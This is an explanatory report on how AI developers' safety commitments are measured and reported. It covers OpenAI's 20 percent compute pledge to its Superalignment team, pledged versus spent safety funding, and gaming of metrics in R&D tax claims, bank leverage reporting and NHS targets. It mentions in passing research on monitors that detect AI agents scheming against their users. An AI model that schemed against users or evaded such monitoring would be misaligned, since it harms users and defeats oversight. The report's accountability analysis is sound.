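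Headcount and effort can move in opposite directions. A team of 80 with five agents each would do 480 workdays of work each day, more than the 110 people did with 3.1 agents each, but a newspaper would report that the company had cut its safety staff by 27 percent.

These sums treat an agent's workday as equal to a person's, though it may be worth much less. OpenAI measured how much work its agents did, not how useful the work was. People also have to choose the questions and check the answers, and checking matters more in safety research than elsewhere because the agents may share the faults researchers are looking for. The number of experienced people would therefore still be a rough guide to how much agent work a team can supervise. To estimate how much work the team does, outsiders would also need to know how much compute its agents receive.

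## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a share of its compute to safety. On 5 July it announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team would look for ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. Its plan depended on compute because the researchers would first build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a vast scale to do much of the remaining work.

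OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. In the first paragraph, OpenAI said that it was starting a team and dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. The first version sounds like a budget for the team, whereas the second sounds like it could also cover other teams' work on the problem.

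Press accounts soon gave more versions of the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described a fixed amount, 20 percent of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post described it as a share of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, took the promise to mean that the team itself would get 20 percent of the company's compute, without the qualifier "secured". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike, who also left out the qualifier, as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

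### What the team reportedly received

The team lasted less than eleven months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

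About six unnamed people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that its allocation was far below the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

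The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the compute shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If these five are right, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise until the power struggle prevented it. Another source said the shortage went back to the beginning, which would make it more likely that nobody ever set the compute aside. Neither account shows that the company made the promise in bad faith.

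The allegation of a shortfall is fairly strong. The sources were taking a risk, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the agreements. Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the claim of a shortage, but he gave no percentage.

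### How much is 20 percent?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The choice matters a great deal when a company is growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 1 unit of compute in the first year and tripled it every year after that.

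| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 40 | 100% |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 level every year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| A twentieth of the 2023 level every year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest if capacity triples each year, which is probably a cautious assumption. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. If that pace lasted all four years, the largest total would be 85 units, or 85 times the smallest.

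The words "secured to date" count against the largest reading, unless "secured" included contracts for future chips. If OpenAI had already contracted for 3 units a year from the second year onwards, it would have secured 10 units in all, a fifth of which is 2. The most natural reading is probably a fifth of the 2023 level every year, which would come to 2 percent of the company's compute over the four years and less than 1 percent in the last year.

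By Epoch AI's estimate, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing capacity was equivalent to about 20,600 H100 chips, or more than 800 for each of the team's 25 members. A twentieth would have given each of them about 200. Leike was right that the amount was not small, even though it might be a tiny share of the company's future compute.

Whether Kahn's report shows a broken promise depends on when the compute was due. If OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the 2023 level every year, it fell short in the first year. If it could deliver most of the compute at the end, a low budget in the first ten months did not break the promise. For example, OpenAI could have given the team 2 percent of the 2023 level in each of the first three years and 14 percent in the fourth. Based on the table's figures, that 14 percent would be only about 0.5 percent of the compute OpenAI had by then.

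After OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, it could keep the promise only if the compute could go to somebody else.

### The senators' question and OpenAI's reply

Two months later, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and otherwise what the real percentage was.

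Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of July that OpenAI had "always intended" the promise to cover safety work throughout the company rather than a single team, and that OpenAI was still keeping the promise. NDTV reported on the letter and quoted a post in which Altman made much the same point.

Kwon's statement about the commitment gave no amount or schedule. The senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI answered no, so by answering yes it avoided having to give one.

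The promise had changed in the course of these exchanges, and the senators contributed by paraphrasing it loosely.

| Source | 20 percent of what? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, first paragraph, July 2023 | The compute it had secured to date | "This effort", after naming the new team |
| OpenAI's announcement, later paragraph, July 2023 | The compute it had secured to date, over four years | Superintelligence alignment |
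| The senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | The computing resources it had secured, over several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

Altman's version omits the original's "secured to date", so the promise sounds like a fifth of all the compute OpenAI has, which would be far more. But it also gives the purpose as "safety efforts", which makes the promise easier to meet because many more activities count towards it.

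### Did OpenAI redefine the promise?

The best evidence for a redefinition is in the 2023 announcement. OpenAI wrote that the Superalignment team's work would be in addition to its existing work to make models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. Kwon's "AI safety" covers both superintelligence alignment and this existing work, so OpenAI could now meet the commitment partly with work it was already doing when it made the promise.

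The timing also looks bad, because the broader description came after OpenAI had closed the team and Fortune had reported the shortfall. OpenAI's priorities had apparently shifted as well. In May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism by describing an approach that, in Kahn's account, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

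OpenAI does have a credible defence. In 2023 it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem, but added that "we expect many teams to contribute", including by scaling up new methods for deployment. A product team that deployed a new oversight method could therefore have had a claim on the compute from the start.

Work on today's models can also help with future ones. Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gives RLHF as one example. If he is right, even a company reporting honestly would struggle to say which training runs counted as superintelligence alignment.

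This defence is stronger on who could use the compute than on what it was for. OpenAI never clearly reserved all of it for one team, but it gave the purpose as superintelligence alignment in 2023 and as AI safety in 2024. "Redefinition" seems a fair word for that documented change. Establishing whether OpenAI had "always intended" the broader purpose would probably require its internal plans from 2023.

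OpenAI's newer monitoring system illustrates how much easier the promise could be to keep under the broader purpose. The system uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitors. This is a different 20 percent from the one in the 2023 commitment, and OpenAI did not present it as part of that commitment, but monitoring is surely a "safety effort". If the system covered a tenth of the 27 units in the fourth year, it would use 0.54 units. That is more than twice what the promise required over all four years on the smallest reading, and about two thirds of what it required on the middle one.

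If Altman meant his wording literally, the promise would be much harder to keep. A fifth of all computing resources in the fourth year would be 5.4 units, ten times what the monitoring would use.

### What is known now

In September 2026, the original announcement was still on OpenAI's website. It included both versions of the promise but no note saying that the team had closed or how much compute it had used.

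A second page may have been further out of date. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry from an automated service that tracks companies' policies, reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI safety page still described a Superalignment team and a commitment of "20% of our compute". If this unconfirmed report is correct, OpenAI was advertising a team it had closed two years earlier, and the commitment on the page left out the words "secured to date". Even then, it would be poor evidence of an attempt to mislead, because companies often forget to update old pages.

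OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the 20 percent. In its August 2026 post on safeguards, OpenAI promises to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research, and Pachocki writes that the company invests heavily in alignment, but neither statement gives a share of compute.

The difficulty of separating safety from other work explains only part of this silence. If Fortune's sources are right about the quarterly budgets, somebody at OpenAI must have known how much compute the Superalignment team received, and working out that figure would not have required deciding which other projects counted as safety.

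OpenAI also tracks its compute closely enough to publish other breakdowns. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company tightened security around its Astra models in August 2026. Within a week, the allocation of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The figures divide compute by type of model rather than by purpose, but a company that can produce them could probably estimate the split by purpose too.

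The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed more about the Superalignment team than about its compute. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever testified that the team had been doing the most important work at the company "for the long term". Zico Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of its research, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that safety work continued across the company but does not show how much compute that research received.

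KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding vision to make money, so the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its promise on compute. OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

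### What the promise left undefined

The four years end in July 2027. Before anyone can say whether OpenAI has kept its word, they will have to choose a meaning for five things:

- The recipient could be the Superalignment team, anyone working on superintelligence alignment, or every safety team in the company.
- The unit could be chips, hours of chip time or processing capacity. Suppose a company has 100 chips and half of them are twice as fast as the rest. If it gives safety 20 of the slower ones, safety has 20 percent of the chips but only 13 percent of the capacity.
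- The baseline could be the chips running in July 2023, those under contract at the time, or everything OpenAI acquired later. It is also unclear whether the 20 percent included compute that OpenAI was already using for alignment. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, and those researchers presumably had some compute before the announcement.
- The schedule could be the same amount every year, a rising amount, or very little until the end.
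- The proof could be the company's word, a published budget or an outside audit. OpenAI promised neither of the last two.

OpenAI could have removed most of the ambiguity in its promise with one sentence. For example, it could have promised to give a published list of superintelligence alignment projects a fifth of its July 2023 compute capacity in every quarter until July 2027, with a yearly audit of how much the projects used.

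*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Its sample disclosure lists the classifiers that guard a product separately from research that does not advance capabilities. If OpenAI disclosed both figures for each year since 2023, outsiders could see how much of its 20 percent had gone to research and how much to protecting its current products.

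## How does pledged money come to be reported as spent?

Developers usually announce funding long before they pay any of it. Once they do pay, the money should be easier to trace than compute, because every payment has a date, a recipient and an amount.

A company pledges money when it promises it publicly, and commits it when it signs a grant agreement or adopts a binding budget. It disburses the money when it pays the recipient. The recipient uses the money when it pays for salaries, equipment or computing. Headlines usually cover only the pledge, and the verb "invest" can describe any of the four stages.

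Gaps between the amounts pledged, paid out and spent are normal. A funder that pays a three-year grant in equal yearly instalments will have paid out only a third of it after the first payment. Paying in instalments is often good practice because the funder can stop if the project fails.

### How a total grows

A developer can enlarge a total by adding up many years of planned spending. The OpenAI Foundation gave no time frame for its $25 billion pledge for curing disease and AI resilience, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. The pledge would be worth $5 billion a year if spread over five years, but $1 billion a year over 25.

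Announcing the same money more than once also makes it easier to mistake pledges for spending. OpenAI promised $50 million in grants in July 2025 and awarded $40.5 million in December, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Between those dates, it launched the same $50 million as the People-First AI Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* later announced the last $9.5 million. A reader who added up the four announcements would get $150 million instead of $50 million. OpenAI described each step accurately, and the money was for community groups rather than safety research.

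A company can look more generous than it is when its figures include its partners' contributions. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation announced $15 million in "combined funding and resources" for mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) gives OpenAI's share as $5 million. If each partner reported the full $15 million in its own annual report, the three reports would add up to $45 million.

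Gifts of a company's own products are harder to value. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) announced a $1 billion commitment of subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) says the effort will start with operators of essential services in the United States.

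If a developer sells a hospital access at half its $1 million list price, and serving the hospital costs $250,000, the developer could count the $500,000 discount as a contribution while making a $250,000 profit. Whether anything like this applies to OpenAI's $1 billion depends on its prices, its costs and how it values the subsidy.

The paper value of shares may be very different from what they eventually sell for. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $26.8 billion was rights to shares rather than shares. The foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million, or 0.025 percent of the stake's paper value. The comparison is a little unfair because the restructuring that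 produced the stake finished only in late October.

Finally, a total can include money that may never be due. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that 14 projects on AI's effects on society would share $1 million, plus "up to" $1 million more. A headline figure of $2 million would be the maximum, and OpenAI could keep its pledge by paying only $1 million.

### A $100 million pledge, worked through

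Suppose the example developer pledges $100 million to safety research over five years. Of that, $40 million is its own cash and $20 million will come from partners. The other $40 million is compute credits, which let researchers use the developer's models and chips for free. The developer values the credits at list price, but supplying them costs it only $10 million.

After two years, the developer has signed grant agreements for $25 million of that cash and paid out $15 million, of which researchers have used $9 million.

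| What is counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| The headline | $100 million |
| The headline without partners' money | $80 million |
| The developer's own cost, with credits at cost | At most $50 million |
| Its own cost per year, on average | At most $10 million |
| Own cash committed after two years | $25 million |
| Own cash disbursed after two years | $15 million |
| Own cash used after two years | $9 million |

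The $50 million is a maximum because researchers may leave some credits unused, and the developer may cancel grants that go badly.

The developer's cash payments are roughly on schedule. It has paid $15 million of the $40 million it pledged in cash, and at an even pace it would have paid $16 million by now. A critic could say that it has paid only 15 percent of its pledge after 40 percent of the time, but that percentage compares cash with a total that is mostly not cash. The headline total did exaggerate how much the developer was giving up.

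The list price of the credits is a rough guide to what they are worth to some recipients, but a poor guide to what they cost the donor. A university that would otherwise have bought $40 million of computing saves $40 million, while one that would have bought nothing gains less.

In the third year, the developer could announce its remaining $25 million of cash as a "new investment in safety". Anyone adding up the amounts in its press releases would then count $125 million.

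### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. That October it announced the AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024) reproduces the announcement, which put the "initial funding" at over $10 million, including money from two foundations and two wealthy individuals, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The announcement gave only a combined sum for all eight contributors. Even if the four companies had supplied all of a $10 million fund, they would have paid an average of $2.5 million each.

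Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said a first call for proposals would come within months and grants should follow shortly after. The first grants came in April 2024 and went to researchers the fund had itself approached. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* said the recipients would be named in July but gave no amounts. It also said the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models.

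The second round is much easier to trace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients and their projects and says they have received more than $5 million in total. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users. The fund had asked for these proposals in late 2024, so selecting and announcing the projects took about a year. The fund's original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, which may have caused part of the delay.

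If the fund holds little more than $10 million, roughly $5 million remains for the first round, running costs and future grants. The Forum does not appear to have published a breakdown. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, an overview page, confirms that some money is still unspent and will go to narrowly scoped research projects. It describes the fund as "$10 million+", so the fund has apparently not grown much beyond its "initial" funding.

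None of this shows that the founders broke a promise, since they never set a date for spending the money, and slow, careful selection is a reasonable way to run a small fund. But a reader in 2023 who took "$10 million" as that year's safety spending would have overestimated it by most or all of that amount.

### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

The Superalignment team also had a fund for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million, "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", for research on keeping superhuman AI safe. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a living stipend and half as "compute and research funding".

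The announcement does not specify how much Schmidt was paying, and he was also a donor to the AI Safety Fund. Adding the two funds together would therefore overstate what the AI companies had pledged. It is also unclear how much of each fellowship was cash. If the whole $10 million had gone to fellowships, it would have supported 66 students, and almost $5 million of it would have been for compute and research.

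OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, but it does not appear to have published a full list of recipients or the total it paid them. It closed the Superalignment team within months of launching the grants, which may have made record-keeping worse but is little evidence of whether the researchers got their money. A few dozen recipients could settle most of that question by publishing their award letters.

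### The OpenAI Foundation and AI resilience

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is much larger and harder to follow. The foundation gave its first short-term figure in March 2026, when its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest "at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. He gave no separate sum for AI resilience.

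Only part of the $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* called it an early tranche of the larger commitment, but Taylor said only that the $1 billion "includes early investments" towards it. Grants to community groups, for example, fall outside the $25 billion because they are neither medical research nor AI resilience. A separate $1 billion for cybersecurity came from the company, not the Foundation.

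Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, later said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million of its grants and would publish them soon. The money was then more than a pledge but not yet a commitment. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models, so only some of the $130 million would pay for safety research in the usual sense.

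Zaremba's post also says that the foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion "over the next year". Taylor had used the same phrase at least a month earlier. If the year restarts with each announcement, the investment has no fixed deadline.

By December 2026, though, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by The New York Times. The foundation had granted only $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 money must have been the $40.5 million for community groups, which left almost nothing for safety.

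The published grants put a rough limit on how much of the $1 billion could be for AI resilience:

- $100 million went to the foundation's first life sciences grants, which it announced in April.
- More than $125 million is for health data, according to Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*.
- $50 million is for 163 non-profits, which OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists by name.

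If all three are part of the $1 billion, at most about $725 million is left for AI resilience and the jobs programme together. The figure for resilience could be anywhere from the $130 million Zaremba mentioned to several times that. The foundation could narrow this range by publishing a table of its grants by programme, with columns for money approved and money paid.

### Google, Anthropic and a shared British fund

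Google and Anthropic both paid into the AI Safety Fund. Google DeepMind also has its own fund for outside research, which the Future of Life Institute's index puts at $5–15 million a year. Over three years, that could total between $15 million and $45 million, so outsiders would need a list of grants to know how much Google had given.

OpenAI's pledge of $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is more precise because it specifies an amount and a recipient. OpenAI explained that the UK AI Security Institute already had a grantmaking process under way and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Joining an existing fund probably gets money to researchers faster than creating a new one.

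It also makes the company's own contribution harder to see in the results. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and a total of £27 million from all partners, of which OpenAI supplied roughly a fifth. OpenAI can fairly say that it supports a £27 million fund with 60 projects, but crediting it with all 60 would overstate its share about fivefold.

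### Checking promises to the White House

AI companies have promised other things besides money. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and safety research. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept these commitments.

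The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole group discussed the rest.

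The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.

A low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promises. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate evidence, and the companies had agreed to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments. Security shows the problem well. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but some may have had good protection that they preferred not to describe to thieves. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Its account of the individual companies fits only the 17.)

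High scores should also be read with care. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for positive steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

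The study provides very little evidence about the size of any company's safety investment. "Advance AI safety research" is a single indicator, so a company with one well-documented project could earn the same point as one with hundreds of researchers. The indicator closest to resources was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, which the researchers judged by looking for evidence of adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned that point, while OpenAI, the overall leader, did not.

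Because the scores depend on published documents, a company could also raise its score by describing what it already does. That would be partly good, since outsiders would learn something. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and suggest a public report about six months after signing. They also want those reports to clarify whether the commitment led companies to do anything they would not otherwise have done, which is the additionality test again. A list of payments could show that a company had spent the money it pledged, but whether it would have spent that money anyway would remain a matter of judgement.

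## How much distortion has been measured in other fields?

Outsiders can rarely compare an AI developer's safety figures with the work behind them. In other fields, researchers have made such comparisons using tax returns, banking data, patient surveys and records of share purchases. They found distortion each time, but usually some real change too.

### Chinese firms just above a tax line

Spending on research and development (R&D) is probably the closest parallel to spending on safety, because both measure inputs and it is hard to define exactly what counts as either. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that lowers a firm's profit tax to 15 percent. The standard rate has been 25 percent since 2008. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales revenue on R&D: 6 percent for small firms,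 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones.

Economists call such a threshold a notch, because a small change in the reported figure brings a large reward. Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million, and reports R&D of 2.9 percent of sales. Another 1 million yuan of R&D would take it to 3 percent and save it about 10 million in tax.

Firms respond by bunching just above the threshold. In tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, Chen and colleagues found spikes at 3, 4 and 6 percent, each only in the size group that faced that threshold. Large foreign-owned firms did not bunch before 2008, when they already had low tax rates. After a reform removed those rates, they bunched at 3 percent like other large firms.

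To estimate how much the programme raised reported R&D, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from the line. The curve predicted how many firms would have reported each level near the line without the tax cut. Compared with that prediction, average reported R&D in the affected range in 2011 was about 25 percent higher for large firms, 17 percent for medium-sized firms and 10 percent for small ones. But about half of the large firms that might have moved up to the line stayed below it, some probably because they couldn't meet the programme's other requirements, such as employing enough graduates.

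Bunching could mean that firms did more research or that they relabeled other costs as R&D. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting counts R&D among administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and business travel. If a firm relabels a manager's salary as research, its reported R&D rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount.

Those other expenses did drop abruptly at each line. For large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The researchers found no such drop at the lines set for other sizes of firm. They also found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales or other kinds of cost.

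The drop doesn't directly measure relabeling, because firms that choose to cross the threshold differ from those that don't. The researchers built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research and the risk of punishment for relabeling. They simulated 30,000 firms and adjusted the model until its results resembled data on actual large firms. In the final version, relabeling made up an average of 24.2 percent of reported R&D among firms that responded to the programme. The share ranged from 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Real research also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median firm.

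Relabeled spending is 24.2 percent of all reported R&D, but it could be a much larger share of the increase. A firm that reports 100 units, with the average relabeled share and the median real increase, does about 76 units of real research, up from 65, and relabels 24. Relabeling then accounts for about 70 percent of the 35-unit rise in its reported figure. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. In an earlier working paper, Chen and colleagues attributed only 30 percent of the increase to relabeling.

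Some of the drop in administrative expenses may reflect honest corrections, since a firm that had not counted all its research might start doing so once the count was worth money. When Chen and colleagues assumed that this explained a quarter of the drop, their main results hardly changed. But the split between real and relabeled research still depends on their model, which they fitted only to large firms.

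The relabeled share also depends on the size of the reward. In a simulation with the threshold at 6 percent, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the share by almost 10 percentage points. The 24.2 percent figure would therefore not hold under a more generous programme, even for the same firms.

### Banks at the end of the quarter

A bank can make its figures look better without mislabeling anything, because they need to be accurate only on the reporting date. Regulators limit how much a bank can borrow partly through the leverage ratio, which compares its capital (roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses) with its total assets. A bank with $50 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets has a ratio of 5 percent. If it gets rid of $100 billion of assets for a few days, the ratio rises to 5.6 percent.

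Repurchase agreements, or repos, are among the easiest items for a bank to reduce temporarily. They are short-term loans secured on assets such as government bonds, so a bank can let them expire before the reporting date and make new ones afterwards. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics* (Bassi, Behn and colleagues) found that 36 large euro-area banks cut their repos by around 12.5 percent before the end of a quarter and by up to 25 percent before the end of a year. The year-end cut is larger probably because regulators also use year-end figures to decide how much extra capital the most important banks must hold.

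A year-end dip might have causes other than window-dressing. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, reports that repos at 23 banks sometimes fell by more than 20 percent between the third quarter and the year-end, but notes that customers may need less from banks in December. Bassi and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation, that lenders were supplying less money. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed the falls to the banks' own reduced demand for repos.

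How much a bank gains from such a dip depends on the reporting rule. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of repos for the first 85 days of a 90-day quarter and $75 billion for the last five.

| Reporting rule | Reported repos | Shortfall from the usual $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of the quarter | $75 billion | 25% |
| Average of three month-ends | $91.7 billion | 8.3% |
| Average of all 90 days | $98.6 billion | 1.4% |

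If the bank shrinks at every month-end, the second rule is no better than the first. To report $75 billion under the third rule, the bank would have to stay at that level all quarter, so the figure would describe it fairly.

Data from banks fit this reasoning. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compared countries with different rules. According to American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt*, the United States and Britain required leverage ratios based on daily averages, while France, Germany and Switzerland used the end of the period. Swings in repo borrowing were especially large among banks that reported on a single date. The BIS warned that under a single-date rule, banks might meet the required ratio "only four times a year".

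The swings also grew after European banks began publishing their ratios in early 2015. BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades* reports that major euro-area banks cut their borrowing from US money market funds by $145 billion at the end of 2017, up from $35 billion two years earlier. This is fairly good evidence that the rule matters, though banks in different countries differ in other ways.

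Window-dressing can distort banks' rankings as well as their individual figures. In its analysis of the rules for the most important banks, the ECB (2018) warned that the practice skews the ranking in favor of the banks that do it most. It could also hurt customers if banks withdraw services towards the end of the year. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, later consulted on replacing year-end figures with averages and preferred daily averages, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

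The 25 percent applies only to repos, which are one part of a bank's business, so the percentage change in its total assets would be smaller. These studies also do not show how much riskier the banks were than they looked.

### Targets in the English health service

In the early 2000s the British government set targets for National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England and published annual star ratings for each one. Managers of badly rated organisations risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt the star ratings, so they offer a natural comparison.

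Reported waits in England fell sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3 percent did, although more people were using these departments. By the end of March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 percent of people on waiting lists in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

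Some of the records were wrong, however. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. If response times are recorded honestly, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly with time. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggested that staff had reclassified slightly slower responses. Inspectors found "corrected" times in a third of ambulance services. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

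In health care, the National Audit Office reported that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some adjustments were made by junior staff following an incorrect procedure, while others appeared deliberate. Later spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Treating every error as deliberate would have overstated the number of dishonest trusts about sixfold.

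Surveys by the doctors' association found that many other hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target limited how long patients could wait for a bed, so staff moved a few trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds.

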